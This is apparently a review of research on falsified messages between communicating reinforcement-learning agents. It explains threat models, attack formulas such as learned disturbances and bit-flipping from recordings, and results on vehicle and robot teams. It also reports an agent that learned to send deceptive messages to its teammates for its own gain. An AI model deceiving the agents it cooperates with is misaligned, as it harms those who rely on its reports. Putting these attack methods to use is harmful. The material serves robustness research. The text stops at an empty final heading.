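# Adversarial messages against teams of communicating reinforcement-learning agents

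## How do learned agents communicate, and what can an attacker do to their messages?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent is any controller that chooses actions, such as the software of a car, a drone, a warehouse robot or a unit in a video game. Each agent learns a policy, a function that maps its observations to actions. In cooperative problems, all agents receive the same reward, and the usual measure of success is the return, the total reward the team collects in one episode. Many such teams also learn to send each other messages. A policy whose inputs include messages from teammates is a communicating policy, and anyone who can falsify those messages can influence the agents without direct access to them. Research on adversarial communication measures how much damage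 falsified messages can do and looks for ways to limit it.

### Training together, acting apart

Most of these teams learn through centralised training with decentralised execution. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of robots trained in a simulator. During training, a central algorithm can use information from every robot. Afterwards, each robot acts on its own observations and the messages it receives over a limited-bandwidth channel. Often all agents run copies of one network and behave differently only because they observe different things.

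Messages are useful because each agent sees only part of the environment. As Foerster and colleagues note, agents have an incentive to communicate only where there are several of them and none can observe the full state. The standard formal model of this situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, use a version with messages. At each timestep the environment has a state $s$, and agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i$ that depends on $s$ but does not reveal all of it. The agent keeps a history $\tau_i$ of its observations and actions. It also receives an input $m_i^{in}$, which the communication protocol assembles from what its teammates sent. Two functions then determine its behaviour (the symbols here are slightly simplified):

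- the action policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i, m_i^{in})$, which gives the probability of each action $a_i$;
- the message policy $\nu_i(m_i^{out} \mid \tau_i, m_i^{in})$, which gives the probability of each outgoing message.

The agents' joint action changes the state and produces one shared reward $r_t$. Training maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

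The incoming message is an input to both functions, so a false message can change both what the victim (the honest agent that receives it) does and what it tells others. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual case, in which agents train in a safe environment, typically a simulation, and attackers appear only after deployment. Every message in training comes from a teammate with the same reward, so the policy doesn't learn to handle false ones.

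### Two test tasks

The experiments repeatedly use two small simulated tasks. In the version of Traffic Junction from *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016), cars follow fixed routes through a crossing on a 14 × 14 grid. New cars arrive at random, with at most ten on the grid at once, and at each timestep a car either advances one cell or brakes. Each car sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it but can send messages to every other car. The team loses 10 points for each collision. Each car also incurs a small penalty that grows with the time since its arrival, to discourage endless braking. An episode lasts 40 timesteps and counts as a failure if any collision occurs.

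With Sukhbaatar and colleagues' simplest network, 20.6% of episodes failed when the cars acted independently and 2.2% failed when they communicated. The advantage grew as the researchers narrowed the cars' view. With no view at all, communicating cars still succeeded about 90% of the time, using only messages to locate one another. Communication helped much less on a harder layout of four connected junctions, where the failure rate was 26.9% without it and 22.5% with it, so the harm a false message can do also depends on the version of the task.

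The version of Predator-Prey that Xue and colleagues use puts three predators and six randomly moving prey on a 7 × 7 grid, and each predator again sees 3 × 3 cells. A catch succeeds only if at least two nearby predators attempt it simultaneously. Each catch earns the team 10 points, so a perfect episode is worth 60. A failed attempt has no penalty in one variant and loses the team half a point in the other. If a false message leads a predator to attempt a catch alone, the predator wastes its move, and in the second variant the team also loses half a point.

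### What the messages contain

The experiments cover attacks on five main message schemes, which differ in how much a false message can influence a teammate's decision. In the simplest scheme, which needs no learned protocol, each agent sends its raw observation, and the receivers feed it to their policies alongside their own observations. A false message therefore enters the policy directly, and the attacker can change every number in the observation, for example to report a car on an empty road.

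Learned protocols are usually more compact. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) lists RIAL and CommNet among the seminal ones. RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning), from Foerster and colleagues, treats sending a message as a second kind of action. At each timestep, the agent's network estimates the value of every environment action and of every message in a small vocabulary, and the agent normally picks the highest-valued action and message. Teammates receive the message one timestep later. A false sender who stays within the vocabulary can only send the wrong message. But the receiver's network is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state forward in time, so a wrong message can keep affecting actions after the attack has stopped.

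Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, attacked raw observation sharing and RIAL on the same tasks by altering messages on their way to one agent at a time. In a large Traffic Junction with up to 20 cars, the most damaging attack lowered the observation-sharing team's return from −28.2 to −261.1. The RIAL team's largest drop was from −25.8 to −32.8. Part of RIAL's advantage probably comes from the set-up, in which the attacker could distort a word but never turn it into another. Each of the four words in RIAL's vocabulary was a pair of values, each +1 or −1, so the nearest two words were 2 apart, and the attacker could move a message by a distance of at most 1. An attacker who controlled a sender could replace one word with another.

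CommNet, the scheme of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, uses continuous vectors. Each of $J$ agents broadcasts its internal state $h$, and agent $j$ receives the average of the others:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'}$$

A false vector enters every teammate's average with weight $1/(J-1)$. A larger team dilutes it, but the formula doesn't limit the vector's size, so the attacker can compensate by sending larger numbers. Some versions of CommNet repeat the exchange before anyone acts, so in the second round the honest agents broadcast states that the first false vector has already altered. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that many communication vectors from the trained cars were close to zero, which means that honest messages would do little to offset a large false vector.

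TarMAC replaces the plain average with a weighted one. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, split each message into a signature $k_i$, which encodes for whom the message is relevant, and a value $v_i$, which holds the content. The receiver computes a query $q_j$ from its own internal state and combines the messages as

$$\alpha_{ji} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\left(\frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji}\, v_i$$

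where $d$ is the length of the signature and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights measure relevance, and a lie can be highly relevant. The sender also supplies half of each score. A false signature that matches the receiver's query well enough can push its own weight towards one and the weights of all honest senders towards zero, which no single message can do to a plain average. A signature that misses the query leaves the false content with hardly any influence.

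In *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) keep messages short with a method called NDQ (nearly decomposable Q-functions), which trains the sender on an objective with two terms. One rewards messages that carry information about the receiver's choice of action, and the other penalises messages for their information content. Useless components of a message drift towards zero, and the sender drops them one by one. On combat tasks in the video game StarCraft II, the method cut more than 80% of communication without loss of performance. The receiver uses the remaining messages to estimate the value of each action, so a false message succeeds when it changes which action has the highest estimate. Because training has already removed most of the communication that makes no difference, an attacker wastes little effort on messages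 that don't matter.

### Where the attacker sits and what it may do

An attacker may have taken over a member of the team. Such a compromised agent still holds valid credentials, so authentication does not expose it. In the model of Xue and colleagues it keeps acting normally, to avoid suspicion, and corrupts only what it sends. One version of their attack blends the honest message with a learned disturbance $\delta$:

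$$m^{adv} = (1-\omega)\, m^{out} + \omega\, \delta$$

An outsider with access to the channel can change a genuine message in transit (message tampering), add a message that no honest agent sent (message injection), or use another agent's identity or an invented one (spoofing). *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), an earlier survey of attacks on trained multi-agent systems, classifies attacks by vector, meaning how the attacker carries them out. Standen, Kim and Szabo's 2026 experiments treat tampering and injection separately. The victim's policy responds the same way to the same false message whether it comes from an outsider or a compromised agent. However, a compromised agent also gives the attacker its own observations and everything its teammates send it.

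A white-box attacker knows the victim's policy and its parameters and can calculate which change to a message will most affect the victim's action. A black-box attacker knows neither, but if all agents run copies of one network, it can become a white-box attacker by extracting the parameters from a single captured drone. Black-box attackers vary in how much access they need. The one in Xue and colleagues' experiments learns by reinforcement, and its reward is the negative of the team's. It needs no parameters, but it does need many practice episodes against the team. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (2021) describes an attacker that trains a substitute model and transfers its false messages to the real one. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the attacker even less access. One of its attacks used only the agents'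 observations and often matched attacks that first train an imitation of the victim, although it falsified observations rather than messages. An adaptive attacker is optimised against the defence actually in use. It can be white-box or black-box, since retraining against a defended team does not require the team's parameters.

The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may change. It can cap the size of each change, the number of messages changed or the number of timesteps attacked. The threat model of Standen and colleagues includes all three limits, while their reported experiments hold the size fixed and vary the share of timesteps under attack. Sun and colleagues object to caps on size because replacing one word in a sentence is a large numerical change but can still look innocent. They let the attacker rewrite messages at will, but fewer than half of the $N-1$ messages that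 reach a victim in a team of $N$ may be false. With nine agents, that means at most three of eight. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) also sets no limit on size, but lets the attacker alter each message with a fixed probability $p$. The two budgets are not interchangeable, because a fixed probability doesn't cap the number of false messages. If $p$ is 0.3 and the choices are independent, four or more of eight messages will be false about 19% of the time, and a defence that relies on an honest majority has no guarantee in those timesteps.

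An attack can reach anywhere from one receiver to all of them. An attacker who tampers with messages can target a single link, whereas a compromised agent in CommNet reaches every other agent because CommNet broadcasts messages.

An attacker's most direct aim is to minimize the team's return, but many attacks optimize something easier to compute, such as making the victim's best action less likely or making its distribution over actions as different as possible from the honest one. Changing the victim's actions doesn't always harm the team. In the large Traffic Junction, one attack that Standen and colleagues tested against observation sharing changed the victim's action at every timestep it struck, yet the return fell only from −28.2 to −29.4 at worst. Another attack changed the action slightly less often, 96% of the time, but lowered the return to −261.1; its changes came at moments when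 the choice of action mattered. An attacker can also aim for a particular outcome, and Sun and colleagues give the example of luring an agent to a dangerous place.

| Threat model | Position | Knowledge | Budget | Receivers deceived | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Compromised agent | Black-box | Penalty for straying from the honest message | All who receive its messages | Lowest team return |
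| Sun and colleagues | Tampering, or hacked senders | Either | Fewer than half of the messages, any size | One victim | Any |
| Standen and colleagues | Tampering | White-box | Size, number of messages and timesteps | One victim at a time | A different action, or the worst one |
| *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* | Tampering | Varies | Each message with probability $p$, any size | All receivers | Best actions less likely, or a changed action distribution |

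Jamming removes messages, whereas every attacker above delivers messages with false content. Developers can train an agent to notice the silence and fall back on its own observations. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) quotes earlier Traffic Junction results that suggest how much losing messages could hurt a team, with a success rate of up to 30.2% without communication and 93.0% with it. The lower figure is for agents that never had messages, and a team that trained with them and then lost them might do worse. False content is potentially more damaging than jamming, because an attacker who controls the content can always send something uninformative and can usually find something worse. Standen and colleagues' observation-sharing team averaged 0.14 collisions per episode without an attack and 22.0 under the most damaging one, though they did not test a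 jammed team for comparison.

### One false report among eight

The rule for combining messages affects how much damage one false message can do. Suppose a drone flies to the mean of the positions that eight teammates report along a line. Seven report 10 m, and one falsely reports 810 m. The mean is (7 × 10 + 810) / 8 = 110 m, so the false report moves the drone 100 m off course. Every further 8 m in that report moves the drone another metre. Sun and colleagues use averaged GPS coordinates as an example of a rule that an attacker can learn to exploit with extreme values. CommNet's average has the same weakness, but a network processes the result before it becomes an action, so the effect on the action need not be proportional.

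If the drone flies to the median instead, it stays at 10 m. With eight reports, the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth largest, so it remains at 10 m with two or three reports of 810 m. A fourth moves it to 410 m. This is why Sun and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the messages are false. Their defence, a vote over subsets of messages, applies the same idea to learned policies.

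The median is less reliable when honest agents know different things. In one of the StarCraft II tasks on which Xue and colleagues attacked NDQ, a single scout can locate the enemy and has to tell two fighters where to go. If only one of the drone's teammates had the relevant information, the report of 810 m might be the only true one, and the median would discard it.

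## Can one lying agent make a whole team fail?

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cooperative team and then replaced one member with an agent whose reward depended only on its own results. Although nobody designed this agent to do harm, it learned to send false messages, and its teammates lost about a third of their return on two tasks and about 70% on another. Later researchers trained agents specifically to sabotage their teams and reported damage ranging from a few percentage points to near-total collapse.

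### A self-interested agent in a cooperative team

Blumenkamp and Prorok's agents move around a grid and can send messages to any agent within a set distance. Each agent encodes its observation as a vector and broadcasts it. A graph neural network, which treats agents as points and communication links as lines between them, then combines these vectors over several hops. For a team of identical agents, one layer of the network computes

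$$X' = \sum_{k=0}^{K} S^k X H_k$$

Row $i$ of $X$ is the message from agent $i$, and the matrix $S$ records which agents are in range of each other. The learned matrix $H_k$ determines how the network uses information from $k$ hops away. If A can reach B and B can reach C, the term with $S^2$ carries A's message to C. A false message can therefore affect agents outside the sender's range.

The researchers used three tasks. In standard coverage, six agents explore a 24 × 24 grid with randomly placed obstacles, and an agent earns a point when it enters a cell that no agent has visited. In split coverage, a wall with a single opening divides the grid. The agents start on the left, but only cells on the right earn points. In path planning, sixteen agents move around a 12 × 12 grid laid out like a warehouse. Each has its own goal and earns a point for every timestep it spends there, up to 50.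 Agents cannot share a cell or see each other's positions, so they have to coordinate through messages.

Training had three stages. The whole team first learned to maximise the sum of its members' returns. The researchers then froze the team's policies and trained the self-interested agent, which they call agent $n$, with the gradient

$$g^n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j} \nabla_{\theta^n} \log \pi^j(a^j \mid z)\, A^n(s)\right]$$

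Here $\theta^n$ are agent $n$'s own parameters, and $A^n$ estimates how much better the outcome was for agent $n$ than expected. The sum runs over every agent $j$ because agent $n$'s messages influence all of their actions. If a teammate's action benefits agent $n$, the update changes agent $n$'s messages to make the teammate more likely to repeat it. Computing this gradient requires differentiating through the teammates' networks, so the training amounts to a white-box attack. In the last stage, the cooperative agents resumed training with the self-interested agent present.

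The table gives the average return of each cooperative agent over 100 episodes.

| Task | Fully cooperative team | Self-interested agent, silent | Self-interested agent, communicating | After the team retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard coverage | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

The silent condition separates the effect of selfish behaviour from the effect of false messages. In path planning, each teammate lost only 1.1 points when the self-interested agent could not communicate and 20.2 when it could. In the coverage tasks, the agent also competed for cells, and this competition accounted for about 40% of the loss in standard coverage and 30% in split coverage. Messages caused most of the damage in all three tasks, and they left the cooperative agents with a lower average return than a team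 that did not communicate.

The self-interested agent gained some of what its teammates lost, and its return was more than twice as high with communication as without it. But its teammates lost much more than it gained. In path planning, it earned 8.6 points more than an average member of the cooperative team, while its fifteen teammates together lost about 300.

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder to reconstruct an agent's observation from its message. Messages from the cooperative agents decoded into their true observations, while those from the self-interested agent decoded into false maps of the area it had covered or, in path planning, a false goal. The decoder learned from the cooperative agents' messages, so this result alone could mean that the self-interested agent had merely switched to a different code. But a second decoder, applied to what the receivers computed from all incoming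 messages, showed that their picture of the covered area had become wrong, which makes deception the better explanation.

The false messages appeared only where agents competed. When the researchers put the self-interested agent alone in one half of a divided grid, with its own cells to cover and its communication links intact, its messages did not affect the others' performance. In these experiments, a conflict of interest was enough to produce deception, even though the agent received no reward for harming the team.

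Retraining recovered about 70% of the loss in standard coverage and about 90% in the other two tasks. Blumenkamp and Prorok describe the result as on par with the original team. That overstates the recovery in standard coverage, where the average stayed more than six points lower. The self-interested agent ended up with a lower return than it had earned when silent. The researchers did not train both sides together, leaving that to future work, so the recovery shows only that a team can learn to cope with one particular lying agent.

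### Training an agent to sabotage its team

Xue and colleagues describe this earlier work as adding random noise to communication in competitive games. That description is inaccurate, because the self-interested agent learned its messages and every other agent was cooperative. Their own experiments do differ in an important way, though, because their compromised agent has nothing to gain except the team's failure. Their attack works as follows:

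1. The researchers train a team with an existing communication method and then freeze its policies.
2. They pick one agent at random as the compromised agent. It acts as before and still computes the honest message $m^{out}$.
3. A small additional network reads the agent's history, its incoming messages and $m^{out}$. It outputs the centre of a Gaussian distribution, from which the attacker draws a disturbance $\delta$. The agent sends either a blend of $m^{out}$ and $\delta$ or simply their sum, $m^{adv} = m^{out} + \delta$.
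4. The teammates act on what they receive. The team earns a reward $r$, and the attacker earns $-r$.
5. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much a policy changes in one update, adjusts the additional network. The process then repeats from step 3.

PPO maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A\right)\right] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[(m^{out} - m^{adv})^2\right]$$

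The advantage $A$ estimates how much more damage a disturbance did than the attacker would expect in that situation. The ratio $\rho$ compares the probability of that disturbance under the new and old versions of the network. Clipping removes any benefit from moving this ratio outside the range $1 - \epsilon$ to $1 + \epsilon$ in one update. The last term penalises messages that differ from the honest ones.

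This penalty discourages large changes but doesn't rule them out. Xue and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001, and in the one example they examine closely, the false messages looked quite different from the honest ones. The compromised agent's messages may therefore look abnormal even when its actions look normal.

The example is a StarCraft II task in which a team of three banelings, units that explode to damage an enemy, must destroy a hydralisk that a medical unit keeps healing. This takes all three banelings together. The team uses NDQ, and agent 0 is compromised. Without the attack, agent 1 assigns the highest value to action $a_3$. After agent 0's false message, it assigns the highest value to $a_1$ and chooses that instead. The attacker only had to change the order of these two estimates, which it did without altering agent 1's observations or parameters. Because the task needs all three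 units, one wrong choice at a critical moment can be enough to lose.

### Collapse and moderate loss

The results for CommNet come from the two Predator-Prey tasks. At the start of the attacker's training, when its messages were still random noise, the team's return barely changed. As the attacker learned, the return fell by 40% in the task without a penalty for failed catches and by 33% in the task with one. This was a serious loss, but the team was still catching prey. The attacker might have done more damage with further training, but Xue and colleagues stopped training it once the return had dropped to preset values of 23 and 20 points, then moved on to testing a message filter.

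TarMAC's performance fell less. On an easy version of Traffic Junction with up to five cars, its success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2%. On a hard version with four junctions and up to 20 cars, it fell from 94.9% to 88.75%, but the 95% confidence interval of ±7.29 points includes the original rate, so this result isn't clear evidence that the attack worked. For NDQ, the researchers plot the win rates in two StarCraft tasks and describe the fall as dramatic.

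Whether such losses count as failure depends on what the team is for. In the easy version of Traffic Junction, the attack raised the share of unsuccessful episodes from one in a thousand to about one in eight. The team still succeeded in most episodes, but a failure rate that a video-game team could tolerate would be unacceptable for a fleet of cars.

More recent experiments found larger losses, though none exactly repeats Xue and colleagues' set-up. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned attack on T2MAC and I2C, two methods in which agents learn whom to communicate with. On a StarCraft task with nine agents, the attack reduced T2MAC's win rate from 81.2% to 27.8% and I2C's from 76.9% to 22.4%. On three other tasks, with seven to ten agents, both methods completed at least 80% of their episodes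 without the attack and fewer than half with it. The main text doesn't state how many agents sent false messages, so these failures can't be attributed to a single liar.

Ma and colleagues also tested messages made up at random within the valid range, and these did almost as much damage. They reduced T2MAC's StarCraft win rate to 32.1%, and in Traffic Junction they did slightly more harm than the learned attack (43.6% of episodes completed, against 45.8%). This seems to contradict Xue and colleagues' finding that random noise did little. The results probably differ because noise added to a genuine message leaves most of its content intact, whereas a made-up message replaces it entirely. The two studies may also have used different numbers of false senders. The Traffic Junction result also suggests that the learned attack was not the worst possible one, since random messages did more harm.

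Standen and colleagues provide the most recent comparison. Their attacker tampers with messages to one victim at a time, so it is not a lying team member, but their Predator-Prey task closely resembles the penalised version used by Xue and colleagues. When the agents shared their raw observations, one of the strongest attacks reduced the return by 26%, from 42.4 to 31.5. The number of prey caught fell only from 4.68 to 4.02 of six. The rest of the loss came from failed attempts, which the reward formula implies rose from about 9 to about 17 per episode. When predators and prey could also move diagonally, the same attack cut the return by more than half, from 35.6 to 17.1.

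Teams were much more fragile in Traffic Junction. Even in the small version, with at most five cars, the attacks raised collisions from 0.01 to more than 1.6 per episode. But when agents used RIAL's learned messages, none of the attacks significantly reduced the number of prey caught or increased collisions in the small Traffic Junction.

In a simple navigation task where three agents had to find the same location, several attacks improved the observation-sharing team's return from 1.56 to about 2.0 when applied at a quarter of the timesteps. Standen and colleagues attribute this to policies that had settled on a mediocre solution, so a forced change of action sometimes led to a better one. A poorly trained team can therefore make an attack look weaker than it is.

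### What makes a team fragile

In Blumenkamp and Prorok's results, a team that benefited much more from true messages did not suffer much more from false ones. Communication increased the cooperative team's average return by only 6% in standard coverage, from 63.2 to 67.1, but by 36% in split coverage. False messages reduced the two teams' returns by almost the same share, 32% and 34%. How strongly the policy reacts to messages probably matters more than how much the team gains from them. A team trained only with honest teammates can learn to rely on messages even where it could manage nearly as well without them, because relying on them never hurt it in training.

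The action changes that Standen and colleagues recorded support the same conclusion. In the large Traffic Junction, attacks on shared observations nearly always changed the victim's action, whereas attacks on RIAL changed it at most 21% of the time and usually almost never. An attack that doesn't change any actions can't reduce the return, however valuable the messages are. The difference probably arose partly because the attacker couldn't turn one RIAL word into another.

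Tasks also differ in how much one agent's mistake affects the others. If one predator's attempt fails, the others can carry on. In path planning, sixteen agents share narrow aisles, and an agent that goes the wrong way can block several others. This may be why the path-planning team lost so much more than the coverage teams. But the three tasks differ in other ways, including the number of agents, so the comparison can't show whether this is the reason.

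False information can also spread when agents relay it. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's network, it can travel several hops within one timestep. In Xue and colleagues' set-up, honest agents can pass on the effects of a lie in their own later messages. Neither group varied the number of hops while keeping everything else fixed, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from relaying.

Ma and colleagues suspect that teams are also vulnerable because learned communication tends to concentrate on a few links. In T2MAC, 30% of the links carried nearly 70% of the communication. They retrained the team while an adversary blocked the most important links. Communication then spread more evenly, and the StarCraft win rate under the learned attack rose from 27.8% to 60.4%. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because blocking links also teaches agents to act with missing information,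 which could make them more robust even if communication stayed concentrated.

### Do more honest agents dilute a lie?

The clearest evidence on team size comes from outside reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* examines vehicles that share what they perceive. Each vehicle runs its laser-scanner data through a neural network and sends the resulting features to the others, which combine them with their own to detect nearby objects. The researchers used simulated views based on real driving logs. Their white-box attacker could change each number in its message by at most 0.1. Random noise of the same size had no effect on detection.

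The table shows average precision, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed objects and false detections. The vehicle counts include the attackers and the victim. Where there are several attackers, they optimise their messages jointly.

| Attackers | 2 vehicles | 4 vehicles | 6 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.19 | 89.93 | 92.94 |
| 1 | 7.55 | 52.31 | 76.18 |
| 2 | – | 28.31 | 54.50 |
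| 3 | – | 12.07 | 35.13 |

With one attacker and one victim, detection almost stopped working. Adding four honest vehicles restored most of the accuracy. But the share of attackers isn't the only factor. When half of the vehicles were malicious, the score was 7.55 with two vehicles, 28.31 with four and 35.13 with six. This may be because several honest viewpoints can support each other. Larger groups also scored higher without an attack, which explains a small part of the difference.

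Attackers did more damage when they coordinated. With three attackers among six vehicles, the score was 35.13 when they optimised their messages together and 51.58 when each optimised its own, assuming that all other messages were genuine. Xue and colleagues assume that compromised agents avoid cooperating so that they stay hidden. Even so, in a StarCraft team of four, two compromised agents learned to do damage in fewer training steps than one did.

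The way the receiver combines the features mattered as much as the number of vehicles. The scores in the table come from a graph neural network that averages messages in its intermediate steps. When simple averaging replaced the whole network, one attacker among six vehicles reduced the score from 92.43 to 41.77, below the 52.31 that the graph network achieved with only four vehicles. The dilution also depends on the attacker's budget being small, since larger numbers in a false message can offset a larger team.

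It's less clear whether team size protects agents that have to act. Detection is a single judgement, so a mistake doesn't carry over, whereas one wrong action in a reinforcement-learning task changes what every agent faces next. Xue and colleagues' TarMAC team lost less in the task with up to 20 cars than in the one with up to five, as dilution would predict, but the confidence interval is wide, so the support is weak. Blumenkamp and Prorok's largest team suffered the largest relative loss. In Standen and colleagues' experiments, the team of up to 20 cars had far more collisions under attack than the team of up to five, but their attacker chose a victim again at each timestep, so more cars also gave it more targets. In all of these comparisons, the larger team also faced a different task or a more complicated layout. A proper test would add honest agents to a team while keeping the task,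 the training method and the attacker's budget the same.

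## How much must an attacker know, and how many messages must it change?

An attacker who can read and alter a team's messages does not need the team's parameters or its reward. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*, built such an attacker from recordings alone. In one of their tasks, it did the most damage per bit when it flipped about 4 bits out of 48. Standen and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the team and asked which message, victim and moment it should pick. It caused about 18 collisions per episode when the cars shared raw observations, but had almost no effect when they used a vocabulary of four words. Symbols alone do not make a team safe, though, because the team that Wu and colleagues attacked also used them and was easy to mislead.

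### An attack learned from recordings

The agents in Wu and colleagues' experiments exchange 16-bit messages. The researchers assume the attacker has already got into the channel, through malware or an insecure network, and has recorded each agent's observations, incoming messages and actions. The attacker never sees the team's reward. Unlike Xue and colleagues' attacker, it doesn't practise on the team, since practice attacks could lead to its detection.

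The attacker starts by training a surrogate for each agent $j$, a network $\hat\pi_j$ that predicts the agent's action $a_j$ from its observation $v_j$ and its incoming messages $m_j$. The surrogates also supply a stand-in for the missing reward:

$$R^{adv} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log \hat\pi_j(a_j \mid v_j, m_j)$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents. An action to which the surrogate assigns a 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one to which it assigns 1% adds 4.6. The attacker therefore scores highest when agents take actions they would normally almost never take. Wu and colleagues take this idea from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour. If a well-trained team mostly acts well, its rare actions are probably bad. This inference would fail for a poorly trained team, such as the one in Standen and colleagues' navigation task.

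A second network, the critic, learns to estimate how much of this substitute reward will follow from given observations and actions. The recordings contain only the team's normal behaviour, so they include few of the actions the attacker hopes to provoke, and the critic has to extrapolate.

A third network alters the messages. It reads the observations and outgoing messages of all agents and produces a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 for each bit $M$. The altered bit is

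$$M^{adv} = \delta\,(1-M) + (1-\delta)\,M$$

The bit stays the same when $\delta = 0$ and flips when $\delta = 1$. Values in between are used only in training. If $M$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.3, the formula gives 0.7, and the attacker can calculate how a slightly larger $\delta$ would change the surrogates' actions and therefore the critic's estimate. A plain switch between 0 and 1 has no gradient, so the attacker could not learn from it in this way.

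Training maximises $Q(v, A^{adv}) - \alpha\bar\delta$, where $Q$ is the critic's estimate, $A^{adv}$ are the actions that the surrogates take on the altered messages and $\bar\delta$ is the average of $\delta$ over the bits. The second term penalises flips. Its weight $\alpha$ is zero for the first 3,000 training episodes and then rises steadily, so early versions of the attacker flip many bits and later ones flip fewer. Wu and colleagues saved and tested versions throughout training, so they could measure the damage at many numbers of flips.

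In a simpler design, the network writes the whole altered message itself. In the task with 48 bits, this version changed 38.7% of the bits, compared with 7.5% for the flipping version, and did about a tenth as much damage per bit. It has to learn to copy every bit it leaves unchanged, whereas the flipping version only has to output zeros for those bits.

### Learned flips and random flips

The simulated tests used three tasks. In Predator-Capture-Prey, two blind capture agents must find the prey using 16-bit messages from three observers. In the partially observable Predator-Prey task, four predators see the prey only when it is close and tell one another where it is. In Speaker-Listener, one agent knows which of three coloured goals is correct, and the other has to go there. The aim in each task is to touch the target, so a collision counts as a success for the team.

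For comparison, the researchers flipped the same number of bits at random. The table gives the reward the team lost per flipped bit at each attack's most efficient point. The researchers counted any number of flips below three as three, to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

| Task | Learned flips | Random flips | Share of bits that the learned attack flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Capture-Prey | 0.11 | 0.01 | 7.5% |
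| Predator-Prey | 0.04 | 0.00 | 28.3% |
| Speaker-Listener | 0.13 | 0.04 | About 8% |

The learned attack did more damage than random flips at every number of flips, though the gap narrowed with fewer flips. There are 194,580 ways to choose 4 bits out of 48, so if only a few of those combinations would send the capture agents in a wrong direction, a random attack will seldom find one.

The effect of random flips depended on what else the agents knew. In Predator-Prey, they had almost no effect however many bits they changed. Wu and colleagues explain that predators can fall back on their own observations when messages stop making sense. Under the learned attack, predators ignored even prey they could see, but the attack had to flip a much larger share of the bits than in the other two tasks. In Speaker-Listener, where the listener has no other source for the colour, random flips did much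 more harm, preventing nearly half as many successful contacts per bit as the learned ones.

A test with random noise can therefore make a team seem safer than it is, particularly if its agents have good sensors of their own. The type of noise also matters, because random flips at a low rate are closer to the mild noise that barely affected the agents Xue and colleagues tested than to the made-up messages that Ma and colleagues found so damaging.

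### The trial on real robots

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison in the Robotarium, an arena of small wheeled robots that researchers can operate remotely. An overhead camera tracks the robots, and the reward depends on how far each one is from its target. Because the arena's rules forbid physical collisions, the researchers counted a contact whenever circles drawn around two robots overlapped in the recorded tracks. They ran three episodes per task.

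| Task | Mean reward, learned flips | Mean reward, random flips | Contacts, learned flips | Contacts, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Capture-Prey | −0.71 | −0.18 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Predator-Prey (recalculated) | −0.78 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Speaker-Listener | −0.43 | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The Predator-Prey row differs from the paper's printed averages. For learned flips, the paper gives a reward of −0.71 and 0.05 contacts, which are identical to the Predator-Capture-Prey results, including the standard deviations. The four robots' own rewards were −0.81, −0.80, −0.71 and −0.80, which average −0.78, and none of them had contacts above 0.00. For random flips, the printed average of 0.02 seems to have lost its minus sign. These look like copying errors, and correcting them makes the attack's measured effect slightly stronger.

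The paper's headline figure for the trial, a 201% reduction in reward compared with random flips, is less useful than the table. In Predator-Prey, the reward under random flips is almost zero, so a percentage change from it could be enormous, and a small correction could reverse its sign. The trial shows that well-chosen flips do more harm than random ones, but without a result for unattacked robots, it doesn't show how much either reduced normal performance.

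Three episodes is a small sample, and the standard deviations don't help much in judging it. Nearly all the deviations for contacts match those of a yes-or-no value recorded at every timestep. For instance, a contact rate of 0.34 has a deviation of 0.47. So the contact figures are probably the share of timesteps in which a robot touched its target, and the deviations describe variation within episodes more than between them. Still, the learned attack gave the lower reward for every robot in all three tasks, and in Speaker-Listener the listener never reached its goal.

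The attack, trained on simulated agents, remained effective when real robots carried out the agents' decisions. Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the messages, so the trial did not test how hard it would be to gain that control, or whether a parity bit or authentication would have prevented it.

### What "black-box" leaves out

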